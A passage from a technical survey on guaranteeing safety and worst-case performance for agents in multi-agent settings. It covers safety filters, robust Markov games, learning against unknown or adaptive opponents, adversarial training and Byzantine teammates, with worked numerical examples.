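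The cart's value, d − v²/6, can serve as h. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 6 m/s, the agent may coast if it is at least 14 metres from the wall. At 10 metres, h is 4 and the agent must brake at 2 m/s² or more, so the filter raises a proposed 1 m/s² to 2 but leaves a proposed 3 m/s² unchanged. The required braking reaches the full 4 m/s² only at 6 metres, where the value-based filter would first intervene.

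The two kinds of filter also differ in how designers find the function. Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation gives the largest possible safe set but takes a lot of computation. For some vehicles, an engineer can write a barrier function by hand, and the filter then needs very little computing power. Wang and colleagues note that limits on the controls make such a function harder to write. For example, h = d − v²/12 would require 6 m/s² of net braking, which the cart doesn't have. At 6 m/s and 3 metres from the wall, h would be 0, but the agent would have no control that satisfied the condition against a full push.

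### Too many dimensions

The usual way to solve the equation is to compute the value at every point of a grid. With 100 points per component of the state, the grid has a million points for three components and ten billion for five. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2005 that programs could handle up to three components interactively, and four or five slowly.

Additional vehicles make this much worse. Wang and colleagues describe a simple car by five numbers: two for its position, and one each for its heading, speed and turning rate. Two such cars need ten numbers, or seven if one car is described relative to the other, and a grid for those seven would still have 100 trillion points.

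RSS avoids the problem by treating each pair of cars separately. The agent computes the highest acceleration allowed with respect to each of the other cars, then uses the lowest of these values. This works only because the rules never conflict. If a car also had to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. In general, safety depends on the joint state of all the vehicles. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that methods for splitting up single-vehicle problems don't extend to groups in general. Researchers have therefore demonstrated Hamilton-Jacobi methods only on small groups or on large groups with a special structure, such as vehicles that plan their routes one after another.

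### Learned safe sets

A neural network can approximate the value without a grid. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) train a network backwards in time. They first train it on the last stretch of time, then freeze that part and use it as the end point for the stretch before. The program looks for good controls for both sides by setting each control to its maximum and then its minimum, and comparing the values of the resulting states.

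In one test, two cars had to cooperate to get past each other at a bottleneck. From ordinary starting positions, 286 of 100,000 runs failed. In another test, a drone with a 13-dimensional state had to fly through a gate. A further test used a network problem with an 80-dimensional state and a known exact solution. There, the method wrongly labelled 2.1% of the unsafe states as safe.

Feng and colleagues then checked the first two safe sets statistically:

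| Test | Share of all states labelled safe | Share that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars at a bottleneck | 4.99% | 3.76% |
| Drone and gate | 3.73% | 3.65% |

The shares are small mainly because most randomly chosen states cannot be made safe, such as a car heading for an obstacle at high speed. No part of the safe sets from two rival learning methods passed the check. The check is still much weaker than a worst-case guarantee. A region passes if it is nearly certain that at most 1% of its states lead to a violation, and a hostile co-agent might be able to steer the agent into those states.

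The same method produced a filter for model racing cars that takes a 128-by-128-pixel image of the track as input. With the filter, a badly tuned controller had no collisions in 50 simulated trials of 40 seconds each. Without it, the collision rate was 56% on the training tracks and 48% on new ones. Fifty trials are too few to rule out a true collision rate of up to about 6% with the filter. A real model car with the filter completed ten laps without a collision, while the unfiltered controller crashed three times on its first lap.

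*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) aims for a stronger guarantee by bounding how badly a learned function can violate the Hamilton-Jacobi equation anywhere in the region of interest. A theorem converts that bound into a conservative estimate of the safe set. A solver searches for a counterexample to the bound and proves the bound if it can show that none exists. In one example, the solver certified a bound of 0.3, then took 22 seconds to find a counterexample to 0.27. After further rounds, it certified 0.27 and then 0.243. Proving that no counterexample exists can take a lot of computing, and no procedure can settle the question for every equation of this kind.

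### Robots that compete

A cautious robot may be safe but ineffective against an opponent. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, studied this problem with four-legged robots that race to a line at the opponent's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a safety filter against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the robot to win with the filter in place, and kept the same filter when it played.

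They proved that a perfect filter, which changes every unsafe action and no safe ones, doesn't worsen a robot's outcome if its opponent also plays safely. The robot can still use any safe strategy with the filter on. So if neither robot can gain by deviating in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original one. The theorem doesn't cover opponents that are willing to crash.

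In simulation, the robot won 76.5% of its games against eight other methods and avoided violations in 90.0%. The strongest opponent won 11% more of its games against the robot than it lost, compared with 54–75% for the strongest opponents of the other methods. This measure understates true exploitability, because an opponent trained specifically to beat the robot might do better. A perfect filter would have prevented all violations, so the 10% of games with violations show how far the learned filter falls short of the one in the theorem.

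Four of the eight methods used the same filter but had trained without it. The filter made them safer by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. These robots kept proposing unsafe actions, and the filter's constant corrections interfered with their play.

Wu and colleagues also tested a real robot against a human opponent, with ten trials in each role. The robot avoided violations in 80% of trials when attacking and 90% when defending, and achieved its goal in 70% of trials in each role. A robot trained with a different method had no violations in its ten defending trials, but it kept away from the human and never stopped an attack. Wu and colleagues leave open what can be proved about filters that are only approximately correct.

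## What can be guaranteed when the game is unknown or misdescribed?

A maximin strategy, a shield or a safety filter protects an agent only as far as its model matches the real situation. The model can be wrong in four ways: it may give the wrong probabilities for what follows each action, rely on false observations of the current state, misstate the agent's own payoffs, or omit some of the actions its co-agents can take.

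### A missing action

Suppose the column player in Aumann's game has a third action, Middle, that the row player doesn't know about. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

| | Left | Right | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Bottom | 6 | 0 | 4 |

The row player considers only the first two columns, so it plays Top with probability 3/4 and believes that this guarantees 3. Against Middle, it averages only 1. If it had known about Middle, it would have played each row half the time and guaranteed itself 2. The loss from such an omission can be arbitrarily large. If Middle paid −100 against Top, the row player would average −74.

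Small errors in the payoffs do less harm. If every payoff in the table is within 0.5 of its true value, a strategy that seems to guarantee an average of 3 guarantees at least 2.5, because an average can't be off by more than the largest error in the numbers averaged. This only helps if the designer can bound the error, which is hard if the payoffs leave out a whole kind of harm.

### Planning for wrong probabilities

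In the repeated two-site game, the attacker came back after a failed attack with probability 0.5. The agent protected site 1 with probability 0.823, so its expected loss was at most 0.903. If 0.5 was only an estimate and the true probability is 0.6, an attacker who always attacks site 1 can inflict an expected loss of 1.05.

A robust Markov game builds this doubt into the calculation. (A Markov game is another name for Shapley's stochastic game.) The designer replaces each estimated set of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set, which contains every alternative within a stated distance of the estimate. The agent then plans for the worst member of the set as well as the worst co-agents. For an agent that wants its security level, Shapley's recursion becomes

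V(s) = value of the matrix game with entries r + γ·min over P of E_P[V(next state)]

where P ranges over the transition probabilities allowed for that state and those actions. If the attacker's probability of returning may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst case is 0.6. The agent should then protect site 1 with probability 0.847, which limits its expected loss to 0.933 over the whole range.

*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024) uses an uncertainty set that makes the inner minimum easy to find. With probability 1 − R the game follows the estimate, and with probability R it may jump to any state. The minimum is therefore (1 − R) times the estimated average of V, plus R times the lowest V of any state. Ganzfried's safe equilibrium treats doubt about a co-agent similarly.

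### The independence assumption

The recursion takes a separate minimum for each entry of each table. This is valid only under rectangularity, the assumption that the errors are independent, so the worst case in one entry doesn't rule out the worst case in another. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, note that without this assumption even single-agent planning can be NP-hard.

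Real errors often have a common cause, and assuming that they are independent then makes the agent too pessimistic. *Robust Strategies for Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two companies share a river. Each can treat its wastewater or discharge it untreated. If only one company treats its wastewater, normal water quality becomes high with probability 0.5 + x, and high quality stays high with probability 0.75 − x. Both probabilities depend on the same unknown x, which lies between 0 and 0.25.

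A company that always treats its water has at least a 0.375 probability of high quality after two steps, because (0.5 + x)(0.75 − x) never falls below that. If the designer lets the two probabilities vary independently, both can be 0.5 at once, and the guarantee drops to 0.25. That would require x to be 0 in one step and 0.25 in the next, which can't happen.

### How much data more agents require

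An agent usually has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. The number of joint actions is the product of the agents' action counts, so a method that samples every joint action soon needs too much data as agents are added. In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024) set out to make the amount of data needed grow with the sum of the action counts. For six agents with ten actions each, the product is a million and the sum is 60.

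The table gives the number of samples needed to find an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The game has S states and lasts H steps, agent i has Aᵢ actions, and R is the size of the uncertainty set.

| Method | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Earlier method from 2024 | H³ · S · (A₁ × A₂ × …) · min(H, 1/R) / ε² |
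| Shi and colleagues | H⁶ · S · (A₁ + A₂ + …) · min(H, 1/R) / ε⁴ |
| Jiao and Li | H³ · S · (A₁ + A₂ + …) · min(H, 1/R) / ε² |

Shi and colleagues' method avoids the product of the action counts, but halving ε takes sixteen times as much data instead of four. Jiao and Li's method also avoids the product, and halving ε takes only four times as much data. They also proved that every method needs at least the amount of data given by the same expression with the largest action count in place of the sum, so little improvement is possible for a fixed number of agents. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the three methods use different uncertainty sets.

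All three assume a simulator that the designer can start in any state with any joint action. Ghosh and colleagues' agents learn from ordinary play instead. Their regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. It also depends on how hard the game is to explore, measured by a coefficient that may be large, but not explicitly on the number of states or joint actions. The researchers have to exclude from the uncertainty set any state that could never follow under the estimated model, because agents can't learn about states they never see. The guarantee therefore covers changes in how likely familiar events are, but not entirely new events.

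### What a robust equilibrium leaves out

These data requirements are for equilibria. In a robust equilibrium, no agent can improve its worst case by deviating alone. That worst case covers only variation in the transition probabilities and assumes that the other agents follow their equilibrium strategies.

Aumann's game shows the difference. It has only one round, so there are no transitions to get wrong, and its robust equilibrium is the ordinary one, in which the row player expects 3 but gets 2 if the column player chooses Right. The uncertainty set of Shi and colleagues protects slightly better against the other agents. For each of its own actions, an agent averages over what the others are supposed to do, then allows for error in the resulting probabilities of the next state. This covers the effect of small departures on the next state, but not on the agent's immediate payoff, and it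 doesn't cover large departures.

An agent that wants a guarantee against arbitrary co-agents can treat them as a single opponent and solve the recursion above. Jiao and Li's method finds such a strategy in two-player zero-sum games. With their uncertainty set, the term for possible jumps is the same in every entry of a table, so it doesn't affect which strategies are best, and the players' interests stay exactly opposed. But a single opponent that represents five co-agents with ten actions each has 100,000 actions, which eliminates the saving in data.

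### Checking a strategy against both kinds of doubt

In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) study guarantees against both arbitrary behavior by agents outside a group and uncertain transitions. A designer specifies a temporal-logic requirement and a minimum probability of meeting it, and a program checks whether the group can achieve that probability whatever the other agents do.

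In the river example with x = 0, a company acting alone can raise quality from normal to high in the next step with probability 0.5. If every probability in the model may be wrong by up to 0.05, the company can guarantee a probability of only 0.45. Two companies that both treat their water can still guarantee 0.95.

How hard the check is depends on what may vary. The middle column of the table covers a simple requirement about reaching certain states, which must hold no matter what the agents do. The last column covers the full logic, in which a group with limited memory must enforce the requirement against outsiders.

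| What may vary | Simple requirement | Full logic |
|---|---|---|
| Each probability, by up to ε | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ |
| A fixed number of shared unknowns, like x | Both NP and co-NP | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Any number of shared unknowns | ∀ℝ | Σ₃ℝ |

A problem in Σ₂ᵖ can be solved by guessing an answer and checking it using a solver for NP problems. The classes in the bottom row involve statements about all possible values of real-valued unknowns, which are usually much harder to decide. These classes are upper limits on the difficulty, and Berthon and colleagues leave open whether easier methods exist. The Σ₂ᵖ results apply only when the group's own strategy is deterministic.

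The limit on memory is essential because no program can settle every case when agents see only part of the state and may remember everything. Berthon and colleagues therefore give each agent a fixed number of memory states, which is more useful than remembering the last few observations. In one of their examples, an agent sees either blue or red, waits for an unpredictable time and must then choose the matching colour. Two memory states are enough, but an agent that remembers only its last ten observations forgets the colour if the wait is longer.

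Their formal definition requires the group to have a suitable strategy for each permitted set of probabilities. Read literally, this allows the strategy to differ from one set to the next. An agent that doesn't know the true probabilities needs a single strategy that works for every permitted set, so a designer should check whether a program has established that such a strategy exists or only that each set has a suitable strategy.

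### False observations

Shapley's recursion finds the best mixture of actions for each state, but an agent can use it only if it knows which state it is in. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, study teams whose observations are under attack. Each agent has an adversary that sees the true state and shows the agent a false one from a limited set of alternatives. The game continues from the true state. The agents could learn to allow for errors that followed a fixed pattern, but the adversaries can adjust theirs to whatever policy the agents use.

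Han and colleagues proved that there may be no policy that is best in every state. A one-round example with a single agent shows why. In state 1, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0. In state 2, the rewards are reversed. The adversary can make either state look like the other, so the agent can't reliably tell which state it is in.

| Policy | Worst case in state 1 | Worst case in state 2 |
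|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1 | 0 |
| Always b | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trust the observation | 0 | 0 |

No policy gets 1 in both states, so the agent has to trade off one state against the other. Han and colleagues also show that a robust Nash equilibrium covering every state may not exist.

A weaker guarantee is provably always available when there are finitely many states and actions. Some policy maximizes the average of the worst-case payoffs from each starting state, weighted by how likely each start is. If state 1 has probability 0.8, this policy is to always choose a, and the average is 0.8.

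But this policy gets nothing in state 2. The coin toss has a lower average but guarantees 0.5 in both states, so it is the better choice for an agent that can't accept a 0 or doesn't trust the figure of 0.8.

### Learning the game while playing it

An agent may have no usable model of the game and have to learn during play. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, consider an agent that plays K episodes of H steps each. It sees the states and its own payoffs but not the opponent's actions, so it can't learn the transition probabilities, which depend on those actions.

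An agent that does not know the game can still approach the minimax value, which is its security level in a two-player zero-sum game. For each state, the agent keeps an optimistic estimate of what it can secure from there and a weight for each of its actions. After each step, it updates both using the payoff it received and its estimate for the next state. Tian and colleagues proved that the agent's total shortfall from the minimax value over K episodes grows no faster than about K^(2/3), so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero.

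The bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has, and the agent doesn't need to know what they are, so learning can make up for an action missing from its description of the game. In the extended version of Aumann's game, a row player that learns only from its own payoffs will average at least about 2 in the long run without finding out that Middle exists. However, the bound covers only the total over many episodes. Early episodes can go much worse, and the argument assumes that the agent can still play the next episode after a bad one.

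Doing as well as the best response in hindsight is much harder. Tian and colleagues prove this with a game that works like a combination lock. At each step the agent chooses between two actions, and it is rewarded at the end only if every choice was right. The right choice depends on the current state and on a secret code that never changes. The opponent picks the next state so that it looks equally random whether the choice was right or wrong, so the agent learns nothing until the end of the episode. With 20 steps there are about a million possible codes, and the agent can only search for the right one by guessing.

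Someone who knew the code would collect the reward every time, so the agent's regret grows by the full reward in nearly every episode until it finds the code. The minimax value isn't affected, because an opponent could always withhold the reward.

Seeing the opponent's actions doesn't solve the problem. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) proved in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* that regret against the best response can still grow exponentially with H, even if the opponent only switches at random between a few simple policies. Repeated one-round games are very different. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock for the first half of a long match and paper for the second, an agent with low regret will score almost as well as one that always plays paper, which wins half the rounds and ties the rest.

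Seeing the opponent's whole policy after each episode helps, because the agent can then work out how any alternative would have done. Its regret against the best policy that depends only on the current state then grows no faster than √K over K episodes. The computation remains hard even if the agent knows the rules of the game. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) reports a similar difficulty with an opponent that never changes its policy, because that opponent's actions can follow patterns that stretch over many steps.

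### Closing the gap to √K

For the minimax value, *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) improved the rate from K^(2/3) to √K against opponents that don't change much, but kept K^(2/3) in the worst case. Halving the average shortfall takes eight times as many episodes at K^(2/3), but only four times as many at √K.

Estimates lag behind a changing opponent. Suppose an agent visits the same state once in each of 1,000 episodes, losing nothing there in the first 900 and 1 each time in the last 100. Its running average loss never rises above 0.1. When it plans its earlier moves in each of those last 100 episodes, it therefore counts a total loss of less than 10 from that state, although the real loss is 100. Giving recent episodes more weight reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier.

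Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* that an agent can achieve √K regret against any opponent, including one that knows the agent's algorithm and sees its policy before each episode. Their agent keeps a collection of guesses about the losses to expect from each state, learns a policy for each guess, and checks the guesses against the results of whole episodes. The result is so far only theoretical. The collection can contain up to (HK + 1)^S guesses, which is about 10³⁷ for a game with ten states (S), five steps (H) and 1,000 episodes (K).

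### When the opponent reacts

Another weakness of ordinary regret is that it holds the opponent's behaviour fixed. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, against a partner that cooperates at first and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Its regret is zero because defecting was the better action against every move the partner made. But if the agent had always cooperated, the partner would have too, and the agent would have got 300.

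Policy regret counts this difference by comparing the agent's total with what the best fixed policy would have earned if the opponent had reacted to that policy from the start. In the example, policy regret is at least 196. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) extends the comparison to plans that change over time, such as cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, which would have earned 302.

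*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that low policy regret requires strong assumptions about the opponent. If the opponent never forgets, the regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes. For example, the opponent might permanently reward one first move and punish the other, so an agent that doesn't know which is which has only one chance to choose correctly.

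An opponent with limited memory may still change how it reacts from one episode to the next, so limiting its memory isn't enough to guarantee low regret. Even if its reactions don't change over time, it may react quite differently to each of the agent's possible policies, and the agent would have to try them all. With two actions, four states and five steps, there are about a million deterministic policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora get regret of order √T over T episodes by also assuming that the opponent reacts similarly to similar policies.

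*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) achieves the same rate for an agent that sees only part of the state, provided its observations reveal enough about the rest. The agent keeps one policy for a stretch of episodes so that the opponent's reaction can settle, and ends the stretch early if the data contradict its model. The paper also proves that no method can improve on √T in general.

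A hostile opponent can fit these assumptions. If it always answers the agent's current policy with the most damaging reply, the best fixed policy is the maximin strategy, and policy regret measures how far the agent falls short of its security level. But an agent can't tell from past episodes whether its opponent's memory is really limited, and a partner that has seemed forgiving so far may be keeping count of past offenses. The bounds of Tian and colleagues and of Liu, Luo and colleagues hold whatever the opponent remembers, but they don't account for how it would have reacted to other policies.

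## Do strategies trained against adversaries hold against new ones?

When a game is too large to calculate an agent's worst case exactly, a designer can have a second agent search for it by trial and error. In adversarial training, the first agent practises against opponents that are learning to defeat it. This often makes the agent harder to beat, but it doesn't show how badly the agent could do against an opponent it has never met.

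### The training loop

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version for simulated robots on which later researchers have built. Let R(μ, ν) be the agent's expected total reward when it follows policy μ and the adversary follows policy ν. The goal is to find

max over μ of ( min over ν of R(μ, ν) )

This is the security level again, but each policy is now a neural network. The program approaches it in a loop:

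1. Hold the adversary's policy fixed and train the agent against it to earn more reward.
2. Hold the agent's policy fixed and train the adversary to reduce that reward.
3. Repeat until the results settle.

Pinto and colleagues tested the loop on five simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper, and trained 50 policies for each. The adversary pushed at chosen points, like the hopper's foot. These pushes stood in for simulator errors such as unexpected friction, which acts as a force against the direction of motion. On four of the five bodies, the agents earned more reward on average than conventionally trained ones, even without an adversary present. They also coped better with changes in mass and friction. On the easiest task, balancing a pole, the two methods did about equally well.

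The adversary has to keep learning, because an agent trained against a fixed adversary may learn only to counter that adversary's behavior. The designer must also decide how strong to make the adversary. Training against one with no strength is the same as ordinary training, while one that is too strong can always stop the agent from completing its task. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that earlier methods relied on the designer to set the adversary's strength correctly. Its method aims to produce a robust agent even when the adversary can choose unrealistically hard conditions.

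Minimax MADDPG, a 2019 variant of a method for training several agents together, applies the max-min idea to groups. Each agent learns as if all the others might change their actions slightly, in whatever combination hurts it most. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) argues that this can make agents too cautious, because an attacker is unlikely to control every other agent.

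### Why a failed attack proves little

If the most damaging adversary found so far reduces the agent's average score to 2, the agent's true worst case is 2 or lower. A guarantee requires a score that the worst case can't fall below, and failed attacks can't establish that score, however many are tried.

If the adversary never tries one of its options during training, the agent doesn't learn to defend against it, and the agent's worst case looks better than it is. The same happens when a designer leaves that option out of the model.

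Some weaknesses are as hard to find by trial and error as the code in Tian and colleagues' combination-lock game. If an agent loses only to one sequence of 20 two-way choices, an adversary that plays 100,000 games at random has about a 9% chance of finding it, but an opponent who learned the sequence some other way would win every time.

The loop may also cycle, as it did in the two-site game when each side replied to the other's last move. In a matrix game, averaging the strategies of two low-regret learners solves this problem. The proof requires the expected payoff to be linear in each side's probabilities, but the payoff isn't linear in a neural network's parameters. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) explains that this can make the max-min solution prohibitively hard to find. Its method changes the game by also rewarding both sides for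 acting unpredictably.

According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), researchers have seen the original loop become unstable even in simple problems with linear motion and quadratic costs. The paper also cites the criticism that the loop ignores risk, so an agent with a good expected reward may still suffer rare catastrophes.

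### A hidden traitor in the team

Li, Guo and colleagues train teams in which any one member may be a traitor. They treat this as a Bayesian game, in which players don't know one another's types. Chance decides who is loyal at the start of each episode. A traitor can take any action, and the others must work out who it is from what they see.

Earlier methods, on this account, choose the policy with the best average over the possible traitors, using only the initial probabilities:

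max over π of the average over types of ( worst case for that type )

Li, Guo and colleagues keep the formula but update the probabilities by Bayes' rule during the episode. An agent can then cooperate with members who have acted loyally and protect itself against the one it suspects.

Suppose an agent goes hunting ten times, each time with one of two partners. One is a traitor and the other always hunts stag. As before, a successful stag hunt is worth 5 to the agent, hunting stag alone is worth 0, and hunting hare is worth 2.

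| Agent's policy | Total when the traitor always deserts | Lowest possible expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Always hunt hare | 20 | 20 |
| Hunt stag, choosing a partner at random each time | 25 on average | 25 |
| Hunt stag with one partner, switching for good if deserted | 45 or 50 | 45 |

The agent in the last row loses at most one hunt, whatever the traitor does. This guarantee depends on there being only one traitor, which Li, Guo and colleagues also assume. With two traitors, the agent could get nothing.

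Learning who is loyal is less useful when the stakes are uneven. If the tenth hunt were worth 500, a traitor could cooperate nine times and then desert. An agent that chose its partner by coin toss would have a 50% chance of losing the 500. Li, Guo and colleagues prove that their policy is at least as good as the earlier kind as time goes to infinity, but the proof assumes that the agent's beliefs settle on the truth, which happens only if the traitor's behaviour reveals its disloyalty.

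The formula uses the worst case for what a traitor does but averages over which team member is the traitor, so the team may do much worse than the average if the traitor is its most important member.

Li, Guo and colleagues report that their agents did better than those from earlier methods against several kinds of attack in a small matrix game, a foraging game and StarCraft II. They also show that when the team's policies are fixed, there is always an attack that does the most harm possible, because the attacker then faces an ordinary learning problem. A trained attacker may still fail to find that attack.

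### Robustness to one disturbance and not another

If training against one kind of adversary protected agents against others, the choice of adversary would matter less. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments to see what makes teams robust. They used 18 tasks involving robot hands, groups of drones, traffic control and voltage control in power grids. For each of three common learning methods, they varied 15 settings one at a time, then tested the trained teams under 13 kinds of disturbance:

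- six affected what agents observed, through random noise or deliberate attacks on one agent or all of them
- six affected how agents acted, also for one agent or all of them
- one changed physical properties such as mass

They also tested whether the teams recovered once each disturbance had ended.

Teams that cooperated well under normal conditions also tended to cope with mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances grew stronger. Robustness to one kind of disturbance often didn't carry over to another. For example, a team that could handle noisy actions by all its members might fail when one member received false observations.

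In 9 of the 18 tasks, technical settings influenced the results more than the choice of learning method. Having all agents share one network, a common practice, could make a team less robust, while stopping training early consistently helped. A better combination of settings raised robustness by 34.78% on average, and by 65.83% for methods already designed to be robust, so some of the advantage that papers report for a new defence may come from better settings.

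The study defines robustness as average performance over the disturbances, so these figures don't measure a guaranteed minimum. Most of the attacks were also mild. In attacks on one agent's actions, a hostile policy had only a 20% weight in that agent's behaviour, whereas a Byzantine agent could be hostile all the time.

### When the data come from a mild attack

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team that learns while it operates, with the same unknown members compromised in every episode. The compromised members see the team's plan and can replace their own part of it before anyone acts. The team has to learn from its plan, the rewards and the states, without seeing what its members actually did.

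For each policy the team uses, Sun and Wang measure how far its worst case falls below the best achievable worst case. They call the total over all episodes the security regret and show that it has two parts:

security regret = return regret + response gap

The return regret is how far the team's expected reward fell below the best guarantee. The response gap is how much further the attackers could have lowered that reward.

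The team can't detect the response gap. Suppose a team of two robots earns 1 each time it carries a load across either of two bridges, and the second robot is compromised. The first robot can hold the load by itself on one bridge, but on the other the second robot can drop it, and the team then earns 0. If the second robot never drops the load, the team earns 1 every time and can't learn which bridge is risky. Whatever rule the team uses, its expected share of crossings is at least half on one of the bridges, and that bridge could be the risky one. If it is, the team's expected security regret over 1,000 episodes is at least 500, although its return regret is zero. Sun and Wang prove the general result with a similar pair of indistinguishable games.

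The same thing can happen in adversarial training. If the adversary never discovers that it can drop the load, the agent has no reason to avoid the risky bridge.

Sun and Wang also give a learning method whose expected security regret is at most about H²S√(AK) plus the expected response gap, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of joint actions and K the number of episodes. If the attackers always do as much harm as they can, the response gap is zero and the average regret per episode shrinks as the team plays more episodes.

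This is a theoretical result with very large constants. With five steps, ten states and four joint actions, the full bound is no lower than the largest possible regret for about the first 20 billion episodes. The method also needs a planning step for which Sun and Wang give no fast algorithm.

They find that the team can do as well without randomising if the attackers see each planned action before changing it. Randomising can be essential if the attackers must choose before seeing the plan, as in Aumann's game.

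### Protecting messages during training

Some recent methods called "Byzantine-resilient" solve a different problem. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026), each agent knows only its own costs, so it exchanges estimates with its neighbours to learn which actions are best for the whole group. An attacker can change or block up to F messages in each round of communication.

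Earlier defences discard the most extreme values, like the sensors that ignored the highest and lowest readings, so their results are close to the right ones but generally not exact. Lee and Panagou instead have agents pass on their neighbours' values. An agent accepts a value only if it receives at least 3F + 1 identical copies (four when F = 1). If the network has enough overlapping connections, every agent's estimates eventually match those it would have learned without an attack. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) extends the idea to a method in which each agent adjusts its policy directly.

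Both papers assume that every agent is cooperative and that only messages can be corrupted. The agents therefore learn the policy that is best when everyone cooperates, which may have a very poor worst case. In the stag hunt, training that was perfectly protected against corrupted messages would lead both hunters to hunt stag, and either could still get 0 if the other deserted. Sun and Wang point out that filtering messages can't undo damage an agent has already done by acting.

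### Adversaries that only sabotage

In a cooperative task, an adversary can often do the most harm by refusing to take part. An adversary that refuses is useless as a training partner if nothing the agent does can help. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this behavior self-sabotage, because the adversary also ruins its own result. One of the paper's examples is the following game, with the agent's payoff first and its partner's second.

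| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

An ordinary adversary learns to play E, which gives the agent −1 whatever it does. Every strategy has the same worst case, so the agent learns nothing about how to choose between A and B.

Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy the agent could follow. This rules out E, because the partner always does better with C or D. The adversary can still use C, which is the best response to A, and D, which is the best response to B. The agent can now guarantee 1.5 by playing A a quarter of the time. Playing A half the time would guarantee only 1, and always playing A would guarantee 0.

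To enforce the requirement, Lauffer and colleagues add a third agent, called a manipulator. The adversary plays with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game, where it learns mainly to maximise its own reward. The manipulator anticipates how its behaviour will change what the adversary learns, and steers the adversary towards habits that hurt the original agent's performance. After training, the designer discards the manipulator.

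Lauffer and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare meals together. A cook trained with copies of itself scored 240 with a copy but only 4.6 with a rational adversary. The cook's strategy relied on both players moving clockwise around each other, and the adversary had learned to go anticlockwise. This is a real weakness because a well-meaning partner might also go anticlockwise.

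Another experiment tested several agents in a game in which two players collect coins and score when their colours match. One kind of rational adversary tried to lower the tested agent's reward. The other kind looked for a partner that a different agent could work with but the tested agent couldn't.

| How the agent trained | Against the reward-lowering adversary | Against the partner-finding adversary |
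|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| With an ordinary adversary | 0 | 0 |
| With a rational, reward-lowering adversary | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| With a rational adversary that increased its regret | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Someone who tested the top-row agent only against the reward-lowering adversary would have concluded that it had almost no weakness. An unrestricted adversary reduced every agent's score to 0 by collecting no coins.

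An adversary that is required to be rational can still harm the agent. In the stag hunt, a rational adversary may still hunt hare, because that is a best response to a partner who hunts hare. In Chicken, it can still go straight, because that is the best response to a driver who swerves. The requirement is also weaker than the one behind optimin, which counts only deviations that would benefit the co-agent given the agent's actual strategy.

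The guarantee also no longer covers real saboteurs. In the game above this makes no difference, because the agent has no defence against E. If it had a third action that gave a reward of 0 whatever its partner did, that action would be the safest choice against a saboteur, but training against rational partners would teach the agent to ignore it. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove their algorithm converges to rational adversaries.

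### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go is a two-player board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture opposing groups. One player's win is the other's loss, so sabotage isn't a problem. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search of possible continuations, and it plays at a superhuman level with as few as 64 visits (the unit of search) per move.

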